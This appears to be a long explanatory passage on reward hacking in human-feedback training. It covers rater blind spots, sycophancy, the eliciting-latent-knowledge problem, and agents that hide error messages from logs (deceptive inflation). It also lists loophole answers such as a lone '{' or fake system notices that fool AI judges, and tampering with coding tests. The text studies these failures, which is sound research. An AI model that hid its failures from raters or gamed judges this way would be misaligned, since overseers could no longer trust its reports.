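A model can also learn the wrong lesson from correct ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that if most users in a dataset are right, raters may reward agreement for good reasons, but a model may still learn that agreement earns reward whether or not the user is right.

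Length and formatting also win votes. LMSYS, the group that built Chatbot Arena, measured their effect by adding a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + γ · d)))

Here, s is each model's general strength, d is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's answer is, and γ measures how strongly that difference sways voters. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that accounting for style changed the ranking of models. Length had the largest effect, and Arena, which now runs the site, describes the effects of headings, lists and bold type as second-order.

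A preference for longer answers is partly reasonable, since they can contain more useful information. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until answers began to repeat themselves. But they also cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to the chatbot's wordy, conversational style. A hurried reader may take length as a sign of thoroughness, and more time would help with that, but it would not change the preference of a reader who simply enjoys chatty answers.

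The operators of such leaderboards keep finding more rater preferences to correct for. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and emotional tone to the formula after noticing that newer models sounded more expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time, which is unrelated to an answer's content. These corrections can go too far because, as Arena's *Sentiment Control* acknowledges, cheerful answers might also be better ones.

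Removing most of the biased data may not be enough to keep such preferences out of the reward. *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of formatting biases, reports that less than 1% of biased data was enough to create a significant bias. This is probably because the rest of the data favored no particular format, so nothing offset a small but consistent preference.

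## Telling a reward model's errors from human errors

A reward model learns some of its raters' errors and adds others of its own. An error that the raters do not share is a reward-model artefact. For example, if a reward model happens to give high scores to answers that end in three question marks, training will produce such answers, but a person who reads one will reject it. If training instead produces confident wrong answers that the raters believe, those answers score just as highly, and readers with the same weaknesses as the raters will accept them.

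Developers can tell these cases apart by measuring training reward, approval and correctness separately. The invented figures below show how many of a policy's answers to 100 questions score well on each measure.

| | High training reward | Approved by raters | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After real improvement | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| After exploiting an artefact | 80 | 30 | 40 |
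| After exploiting a blind spot | 80 | 75 | 45 |

When a policy exploits an artefact of the reward model, training reward rises and human approval falls. When it exploits a blind spot in the raters, both rise but correctness does not. A developer who measures only reward and approval cannot distinguish an exploited blind spot from real improvement, because both measures rise in either case. Measuring correctness requires something more reliable than the raters' judgement, such as an answer key, a thorough set of tests or an expert with plenty of time.

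### Summaries that no rater wanted

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. To find out how far they could trust their reward model, they trained policies against an early version of it, some with a strong KL penalty and some with a weak one. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

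A little training improved the summaries. As the researchers loosened the penalty further, the reward model's predicted scores kept rising, but the raters' approval peaked and then fell. Eventually the predicted scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. For a post complaining about an unrepaired fridge, the most heavily trained policy wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with "pls halp". It used much the same phrases for posts about gymnastics, a new colleague and a job search.

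Reward rose while human approval fell, so the error was in the reward model. The experiment could not have revealed an error in human judgement in the same way, because it used human approval to measure quality. Earlier work on summaries found something closer to a human error. Stiennon and colleagues recount that raters in that work gave high marks to summaries the researchers thought fairly poor, and liked summaries that copied from the original text.

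A more accurate reward model would only have predicted those raters' taste better. Stiennon and colleagues instead trained their raters, giving them detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and sending them regular feedback. The raters then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). This training brings raters' judgments closer to the researchers', but it doesn't correct errors that both groups make.

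### How much training a reward model can bear

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall more precisely. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, trained policies against the smaller models, and then scored the policies' outputs with the gold model.

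They expressed distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. There the gain followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods (the paper writes them as α and β, but β already stands for the strength of the KL penalty here). Roughly, a sets how fast the policy improves at first, and b sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement.

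For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, it peaks at d ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, with a gain of 1.8. The gain falls to zero at a divergence of about 148. If a better reward model lowers b to 0.3, the peak moves to a divergence of about 106, with a gain of 3.1. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before quality falls.

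In the experiments, b shrank as reward models grew, while a stayed about the same for reinforcement learning. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to answers unlike any the reward model had learned from. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that length is always good, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in those comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

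Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters exploited its reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable policies exploit errors more. But they compared only two sizes of policy, and considered neither powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

The experiment also excludes rater blind spots by design, because whatever the gold model scores highly counts as good. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. Human raters sometimes choose an output that only looks like what they want, as in an earlier experiment where a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball. If the gold model had such a weakness, its score would have risen as the policy exploited it.

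### What current reward models get wrong

Larger reward models and better data have not removed these errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models, including the best available, and still found biases towards length, agreement with the user and overconfidence. Scores also depended on the order of the answers and on whether an answer was written in the style of a particular model. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models do little better than chance in the hardest setting of a benchmark that controls for style.

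A list of a reward model's biases does not show which are artefacts of the model and which people share. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies six exploitable preferences in one reward model, including preferences for padding, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. People may well be impressed by some of these too. Finding out requires showing people the same answers.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with human raters on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to have more of one feature while changing as little else as possible. Four reward models scored each pair, and three people voted on 100 pairs per feature. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, which suggests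 the errors were the reward models' own. For lists, they disagreed only about 15% of the time, because people also liked the lists.

The researchers then retrained the reward models on extra comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the effect varied greatly by feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
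|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The retraining helped most where the reward models had differed most from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases in disagreement with people to overcorrection, because the original reward models had favoured lists and flattery no more often than people did. But this measure takes the human majority as the standard, so a reward model that reproduced every human error would score perfectly. If people are wrong to prefer a flattering answer, a reward model that disagrees with them more may have improved.

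### When a reward model exaggerates a human bias

Some errors come partly from the raters and partly from the reward model. In the data used to train Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. The jargon may not have caused this slight preference, since the more technical answers may also have been more informative. When people compared answers that differed mainly in jargon, they liked it less than the original data suggested, while the reward models strongly favoured it. On average across all five features studied, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

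Both people and reward models show a bias toward length. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve summaries by editing them, then checked whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited versions. People preferred 88.6% of the edits that made a summary longer and 76.2% of those that made it shorter, a gap of about 12 percentage points. For their larger reward model, the figures were 89.2% and 66.0%, a gap of about 23 points. Some of the human gap may reflect real differences in quality, but the extra 11 points come from the reward model.

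A policy trained on such a reward might at first give longer answers that raters approve of but that are no more accurate, which matches the pattern of a blind spot. With more training, the answers become longer than anyone wants and approval falls, which matches the pattern of an artefact. A developer who stops training when approval peaks avoids the artefact but may keep all of the blind spot.

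Training can also exaggerate raters' errors when the reward model predicts their preferences exactly. In the earlier example of the confident wrong answer, the reward model reproduced the raters' 56% preference exactly, yet training to the optimum multiplied that answer's odds by 11. This happens because training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely, rather than matching the raters' proportions.

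### Whether better reward models leave the blind spots

A reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would add no errors of its own but would reproduce all of theirs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this case for users who state a false belief, assuming unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one is above zero. Light training on such a reward makes the policy more likely to agree with the false belief.

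A few corrections that raters strongly prefer can outweigh a mild, widespread preference for agreement, because the average log-odds matters here, not the number of pairs that agreement wins. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time on nine pairs in ten, and only 5% of the time on the remaining pair, where the correction is especially convincing. The log-odds are +0.20 and −2.94, and their average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about −0.11, so the reward favours correction on average even though raters lean towards agreement on nine pairs in ten.

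Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favour agreement. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made the output more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. This is good evidence that the reward determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. But no human raters judged these answers, so the 30% to 40% may include the reward models' own errors as well as errors that human raters would make.

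Developers often train several reward models and combine their scores, so that one model's odd preference counts for less. This helps only if the models err differently. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared such defences on sycophancy, measured by how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 34.1% before reinforcement learning and 67.6% after. Averaging the scores of several reward models lowered it only to 49.8%. A related defence, which looks for answers on which reward models disagree, lowered it to 47.6%. The researchers attribute this defence's weakness to biases the models shared from their training data.

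The researchers' own method reached 36.4%. They trained one policy, the Hacker, to find answers that a reward model overrated, and a classifier, the Auditor, to detect such answers from the reward model's internal activity. They then used the Auditor during ordinary training to cut the reward for suspicious answers. They had checked the Auditor's examples of good answers against measures of correctness, so its training drew on information that the raters' choices did not contain. Even if agreement with users is partly a human blind spot, the result therefore does not show that a technical fix can remove it using those choices alone. The researchers acknowledge that flaws in the preference data may need other remedies.

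Beigi and colleagues also found that exploitation spread from one task to another. They trained a Hacker only on coding, where it could score well by writing the expected test results into its program or by tampering with the tests. Its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although sycophancy had earned it no reward. Training on sycophancy likewise raised the rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%. A faulty automatic check could therefore make a model more likely to go along with its users' mistakes, even if no rater had rewarded agreement.

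The result does not establish that the Hacker had learned a general aim of satisfying whoever judges it, because a policy that had become less sure of its answers for any reason would also give them up more readily when challenged. The Hacker's training was also unusual in rewarding it for escaping detection as well as for scoring highly.

Collecting new human comparisons during training works well against artefacts. Raters who see "pls halp" reject it, and the next reward model learns to score it low. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds b · d · log k to the final gold score. With the invented values above (b = 0.4, d ≈ 4.5), four rounds would add about 2.5 to a gain of 1.8. But raters who believe a falsehood will approve it again, giving the next reward model more evidence in its favour. Wang,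 Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and the evaluators that score them often develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other.

Correcting a blind spot takes knowledge that the raters lack. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the policy more sycophantic. To apply it, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement and must know which beliefs are false. They can do this for common misconceptions, but not for errors they share with their raters.

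Better reward models may increase the harm from the blind spots that remain. When artefacts no longer spoil the output, developers have less reason to stop training early or keep a strong KL penalty. In the example of the confident wrong answer, if developers halved the penalty, the same slight human preference would multiply that answer's odds by about 120 instead of 11.

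## Seeming correct and being correct as rival solutions

Suppose a reward model reproduces its raters' judgements exactly. A policy can earn reward by giving true answers or by giving answers that raters will accept. The two strategies produce the same answers wherever the raters judge correctly. For example, if raters can multiply, both strategies give 408 for 17 × 24, so testing a policy on any number of multiplication problems won't show which strategy it has learned.

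Being correct and seeming correct to raters lead to different answers only on questions that raters get wrong. On those questions, as Cotra argues, the answer that raters accept earns more reward. The ratings therefore either fail to favour one rule over the other or favour the one that the developers did not intend. The difference matters most after training, when people ask questions whose answers they could not have rated correctly. What the model does then may depend on which rule was easier to learn.

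### Reasoning about the rater or as the rater does

Paul Christiano described the two possibilities in a 2015 essay, *Two Kinds of Generalization*. He imagined a system that learns to label videos from examples labelled by people. It could learn to predict which label a person would choose by reasoning about the person. Or it could learn to connect videos with descriptions roughly as a human brain does, and so recognise an apple for itself. Both systems label ordinary videos correctly. But if a video shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple, the system that predicts people may answer "apple", because a person might take the money.

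The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, later turned this distinction into a more exact problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if a plan is carried out, and people approve the plans that end with the diamond in view. Some of those plans keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must represent the tampering in its calculations. The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

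Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the forecast video would believe and gives that as its answer. After an undetectable theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

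If the developers train only on cases that people judge correctly, both reporters get a perfect score, but if people make any systematic error, the human simulator copies it and scores higher than the other reporter.

Better labels only partly solve the problem. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, and a trusted person exploits weakness 9 and then labels the result. The people watching think only of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, so they conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates those viewers now loses points, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, does not. This second reporter will still give the wrong answer if the vault's AI exploits a weakness that depends on physics nobody understands.

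### Simplicity

Since labels alone cannot guarantee the direct translator, Christiano and colleagues looked for other ways to make training prefer it, such as penalising complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only rules for finding each human concept inside the predictor. The penalty therefore favours the direct translator as long as those rules are short.

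The translator's rules may not stay short. If the predictor represents people as people, a simple rule can count those in a room. If it represents only atoms, the translator needs rules that lead from atoms to molecules to bodies. Simulating a human viewer is equally complex in both cases, so the simulator becomes the simpler solution if the predictor is large enough and its concepts are different enough from ours. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example with atoms is not realistic, but they find it plausible that translation is already complex for existing networks, whose inner workings are hard to follow. How much simplicity favors the truthful translator thus depends on how closely a model's concepts resemble ours, and we can't count on that resemblance lasting as models improve.

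### Computing cost

A solution that is simple to describe can still take a very long time to run. In 2015 Christiano expected a search for simple programs to favour reasoning about the human, and a search for small circuits, which can carry out only a few steps, to favour reasoning as the human does.

The vault example shows why limited computation might favour truthful answers. To answer even one question, a human simulator has to interpret the video as a person would, while a direct translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out. The computation saved may grow with the predictor's size, because a larger predictor has done more work that the translator can reuse.

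This approach has two difficulties. If the predictor tracks ten trillion variables, a translator may have to consult very many of them. And simulating a person takes little computation if the training questions are easy for people. Very hard questions do not necessarily help, since neither reporter could decode an encrypted message, for example. Developers would need questions that take people a lot of reasoning to answer but whose answers the predictor already contains. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a dataset exists, and they found this approach more promising than those they had considered earlier.

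*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising a reporter for relying on results that appear late in the predictor's calculations. Normally the predictor computes whether a thief takes the diamond before it computes whether anyone will notice, so the truth is available earlier. But suppose a thief rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then establish that viewers will believe the diamond is safe before it establishes whether the thief will take it, so the answer viewers would accept is available before the true one.

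The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter can earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video. Whenever simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, so is this trick.

### What the network has already learned

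These comparisons assume that the human simulator has to build its model of people from scratch. But a predictor that forecasts what people do already has such a model, and according to Christiano and colleagues, a reporter trained together with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse that model. That removes much of the simulator's disadvantage.

The direct translator benefits from earlier learning too, since the predictor also represents the facts. The remaining difference is whether the truth or what a person would say is easier to find in the network. In a language model, what a person would say is probably easier to find, because pretraining consists of predicting what people write. The advantage may be small on subjects where people mostly write what is true.

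Christiano and colleagues put little weight on this argument because a reporter that couldn't reuse the predictor's model of people could still build its own. They therefore concentrated on that harder case.

None of these arguments gives the probability that training produces a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe a single case in which it fails, however unlikely. Their counterexamples show that no method they examined guarantees a direct translator, but ordinary training might still often produce one. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method exists that works even in the worst case.

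### Raters who see only part of what happened

A theorem shows more firmly what the ratings themselves favour. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an agent whose rater sees only part of what happens, such as a log file. They assume that the same events always produce the same log. The rater cares about what really happened, forms a belief about it from each log, and compares logs by their expected value under those beliefs. The rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The developers, however, train the reward model as if the rater had seen everything.

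Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, O(s) the log it produces, and B(s′ | O(s)) the probability that the rater, having read this log, assigns to events s′. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns the value that the rater expects:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

The sum runs over all the events s′ that the rater considers possible. Averaging G over everything a policy does gives its true value, J. Averaging G_obs gives its apparent value, J_obs, which training rewards. The rater's overestimation error, E⁺, is the average amount by which events look better than they are, and the underestimation error, E⁻, is the average amount by which they look worse.

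Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, which in the theorem is a truly optimal one:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value than the reference.
- **Overjustification** means that the policy has a lower underestimation error but also a lower true value. A doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, which leaves the supervisor better informed but no time to plan.

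The theorem states that if the policy with the highest apparent value is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not have the highest apparent value, then the policy that training rewards most shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that apparent value minus true value always equals E⁺ − E⁻. Moving from the truly optimal policy to the one with the highest apparent value raises apparent value and lowers true value, so E⁺ − E⁻ must rise, which requires E⁺ to rise or E⁻ to fall.

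In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 6 points instead of 5. When the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, the rater cannot tell whether the agent stopped after installing the drivers or hid a failure.

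Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a rater who reads the log from a hidden failure thinks it 50% likely that the agent hid a failure. An openly logged failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the rater values it correctly. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the rater values it at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Success is worth 11 either way. Logging errors openly therefore averages 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, while hiding them averages 3.0 but appears to the rater to average 4.5.

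| Policy | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training rewards hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. A more suspicious rater would prevent this, since training stops rewarding hiding once suspicion passes 5/6, or about 83%. But suspicion can also make training reward the wrong policy when CUDA rarely installs. The best policy is then to stop after installing the drivers, but a rater with 90% suspicion thinks the resulting log probably hides a failure. Training therefore rewards attempting a CUDA installation that will probably fail, because the failure would at least be visible, which is overjustification.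 The agent doesn't need to know anything about its rater in either case.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem compares policies that are exactly optimal, with unlimited data and no KL penalty. It does not establish whether gradient descent reaches the best-looking policy or how large the loss is. In the first case above, the loss from hiding errors is only half a point.

The rater's belief can be any probability distribution, but it must not depend on which policy produced the log. If it did, a rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would be right about its value on average, so its apparent and true value would coincide. Lang and colleagues concede that real people do not calculate expected values or hold beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. They regard their model of how people choose as optimistic, and expect problems in practice to be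 at least as bad.

### Correcting for what raters believe

If developers knew what raters believed, they could account for those beliefs when interpreting the ratings. In the researchers' simulations, a learner given the rater's exact beliefs found the best policy in three of four cases in which ordinary training did not. In the remaining case, the first CUDA case, it still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so developers can infer only an average value for the two kinds of success from the ratings. The same ratings could come from a rater who values success much more when the messages are suppressed, and more ratings of the same logs cannot rule this out.

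Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the idea more realistic by assuming that people judge a few features of an outcome rather than every detail. In the case of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball, developers who know that the raters believed the grasp was real can credit the approval to grasping and reward real grasps from then on. The same method covers raters who see everything but misunderstand it, such as someone who reads a whole proof and misses the flaw.

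If raters' beliefs vary enough, their ratings show how much they value each feature. Suppose a rater values programs that work and are easy to read. If they believe every program they see has both qualities, and give each one 10 points, the split could be 10 and 0 or 5 and 5. If they then give 7 points to a program they believe works but is hard to read, working must be worth 7 points and readability 3. This is true even if the program doesn't really work, because the rating depends on what the rater believes.

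Developers do not have an exact list of the features people use, but Lang and Forré prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows, and if the ratings still determine a single answer within it. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. The proposal is theoretical so far, and it requires a way to tell which features an output really has. Reading that from a model's internal state is close to the direct translator's task. Still, the proposal shows that detailed knowledge of raters' mistakes can help developers correct for them as well as help a policy exploit them.

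### When being correct wins

Easy checking removes the reward for merely seeming correct. If the rater in the first CUDA case always learned about hidden failures, they would rate hiding errors at its true value of 3.0, below the 3.5 for open installation. Occasional checks can be enough. With 50% suspicion, the rater would have to investigate more than two-thirds of the logs that do not mention CUDA for a hidden failure to look worse on average than an open one. With 80% suspicion, investigating one in six would be enough.

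Where checking takes a lot of effort, rater errors have to be rare for training to favor a direct translator over a human simulator. How rare depends on how much harder the simulator is to learn. Suppose that describing the simulator takes 10,000 bits more than describing the translator, and that each rater error it reproduces saves 10 bits. (Both numbers are invented, and gradient descent does not literally count bits.) With a million labels and an error rate of 0.1%, the simulator reproduces 1,000 errors and the two solutions tie. At 0.01%, the translator is ahead by 9,000 bits. With ten million labels at that lower rate, they tie again, because the simulator's extra description length is fixed while the number of bits it saves grows with the number of errors.

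Christiano and colleagues reason similarly that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, developers can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. If training takes a billion examples, the rate might need to be below one in a billion. They suggest having an AI critic point out how a judgement might be wrong, so that people can decline to judge doubtful cases. The errors that Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed show that ordinary ratings have far higher error rates than these.

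The truth also has an advantage when it is easier to compute than what raters will accept. For example, multiplying 17 by 24 is easier than working out how a particular rater might get it wrong. But when a user states a false belief and asks whether it is right, the answer raters will accept is already in the question, and repeating it takes less work than finding the truth.

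## How training finds exploitable errors without modelling the rater

A policy can learn to exploit its raters' errors without simulating the raters or working out what they believe. It only has to produce an answer that they wrongly accept. Training then makes similar answers more likely, whatever the reason for the reward.

### The policy-gradient update

The usual algorithms for feedback training are policy-gradient methods. They build on a rule that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, called REINFORCE:

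Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ is the policy's weights, and Δθ is the change to them after the policy gives answer y to prompt x. ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. The reward is r, the baseline b is roughly the reward the policy usually receives, and α is a small positive step size. The update makes an answer more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. Williams proved that, on average, these steps move the weights in a direction that raises the expected reward.

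The rater enters this formula only as the number r. Williams called the method "non-model-based" because it never estimates how reward depends on the output. Lambert's *RLHF Book* shows that the same holds for tasks with many steps. How the environment responds to the policy's actions affects what happens but does not depend on the policy's weights, so it drops out of the gradient. The update is therefore the same whether a rater approves an answer because it is right or because it sounds right.

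Suppose a single weight decides whether a policy gives a careful answer or a confident wrong one, and it gives the wrong one 10% of the time. If raters give that answer 1 point against a baseline of 0.5, then with α = 1 one such answer raises its probability from 10% to about 15%. Averaged over both answers, the weight changes by

α · p · (1 − p) · (average reward of the wrong answer − average reward of the careful one)

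where p is the probability of the wrong answer. At 10%, p · (1 − p) is 0.09. If the policy gave the wrong answer only once in a thousand tries, it would be about 0.001, and learning would start some 90 times more slowly. If the policy never gave it, training would never register that raters would have accepted it.

OpenAI's teaching guide *Vanilla Policy Gradient* explains that a policy explores only by sampling actions from its current version. The policy typically becomes less random during training, because updates push it to exploit rewards it has already found.

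### The robot hand

The best-known early example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes joint work with DeepMind. An agent starts by acting randomly. From time to time a person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal, and a reward model learns from these choices. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it.

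An agent that begins with random movements has no knowledge of people or of how hard it is to judge depth on a flat screen. Some of its early movements presumably put the hand in front of the object, and people preferred those clips. A fake grasp was probably easier to find by chance than a real one, since the hand only has to be somewhere on the line between the camera and the object.

OpenAI wrote that such policies "trick the evaluators", but a policy can do this without intending to. The people watching made the mistake themselves, so the error came from human perception and was not just an artefact of the reward model. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people estimate depth.

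### Which errors training finds first

Raters may have many blind spots, and a policy will not exploit all of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether one can predict which blind spot a policy will exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths problems with whole-number answers. An AI judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. Some judges of this kind wrongly accept a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

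The researchers studied 14 patterns of this kind and took two measurements of each before training. The false positive rate was the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepted the pattern as a correct answer. The propensity was how often the policy produced the pattern, estimated from 4,000 sampled answers. Multiplying the two gives the pattern's exposure:

exposure = propensity × false positive rate

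Each training step used 256 answers, so a pattern's expected number of rewards per step is 256 times the rate at which the policy produces it times the rate at which the judge accepts it. A pattern produced 2% of the time and accepted 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). One produced 0.3% of the time and accepted 90% of the time earns about 0.7. The second pattern is more likely to fool the judge when it appears, but training rewards the first more than four times as often.

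To separate the two factors, Lyu and colleagues controlled the policy's propensities by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with each pattern. They made three versions of the policy, each with these percentages assigned to the patterns differently, so that the same judge, with the same weaknesses, faced policies with different habits. The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three control runs with a policy that had not been seeded with the patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests.

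Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to be exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest false positive rate in six of those runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it had neither.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation of a pattern began. It began after the pattern had been rewarded a few hundred times, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. The researchers' fitted formula predicts that exploitation starts at about step 90 for the first pattern in the example above and at about step 410 for the second, which is after their runs ended at step 300.

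In six further runs, the researchers seeded only two patterns and chose them so that exposure pointed to one and a single factor to the other. They recorded their predictions before training. Two of the runs, both with the same judge, show the contrast:

| Run | Pattern | Propensity | False positive rate | Expected rewards per step | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
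| A | Claim that a proof exists | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| B | Claim that a proof exists | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| B | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. On ordinary answers, one judge scored 97.9% and the model it was built from scored 93.3%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted the answer "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. Accuracy on ordinary answers barely reflects this weakness, because an untrained policy almost never answers "{".

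### Why hard problems matter

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs, a policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse.

The likely reason lies in the baseline. Lyu and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples several answers to the same question and compares each with the group, replacing r − b in the update with a group-normalised advantage:

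A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If rewards are 0 or 1 and the judge accepts a share q of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of √(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

| Accepted answers in a group of eight | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | −0.4 |
| 4 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| 6 | +0.5 | −1.6 |

On a hard problem, a fake answer may be the only one the judge accepts, so its advantage is about 2.5. On an easy problem, the judge might also accept five correct answers, and the fake answer's advantage is then about 0.5. Failed attempts at cheating are also penalized more on easy problems, because most other answers succeed.

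A flawed pattern therefore gains, on average, only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. Its average advantage is roughly

(false positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

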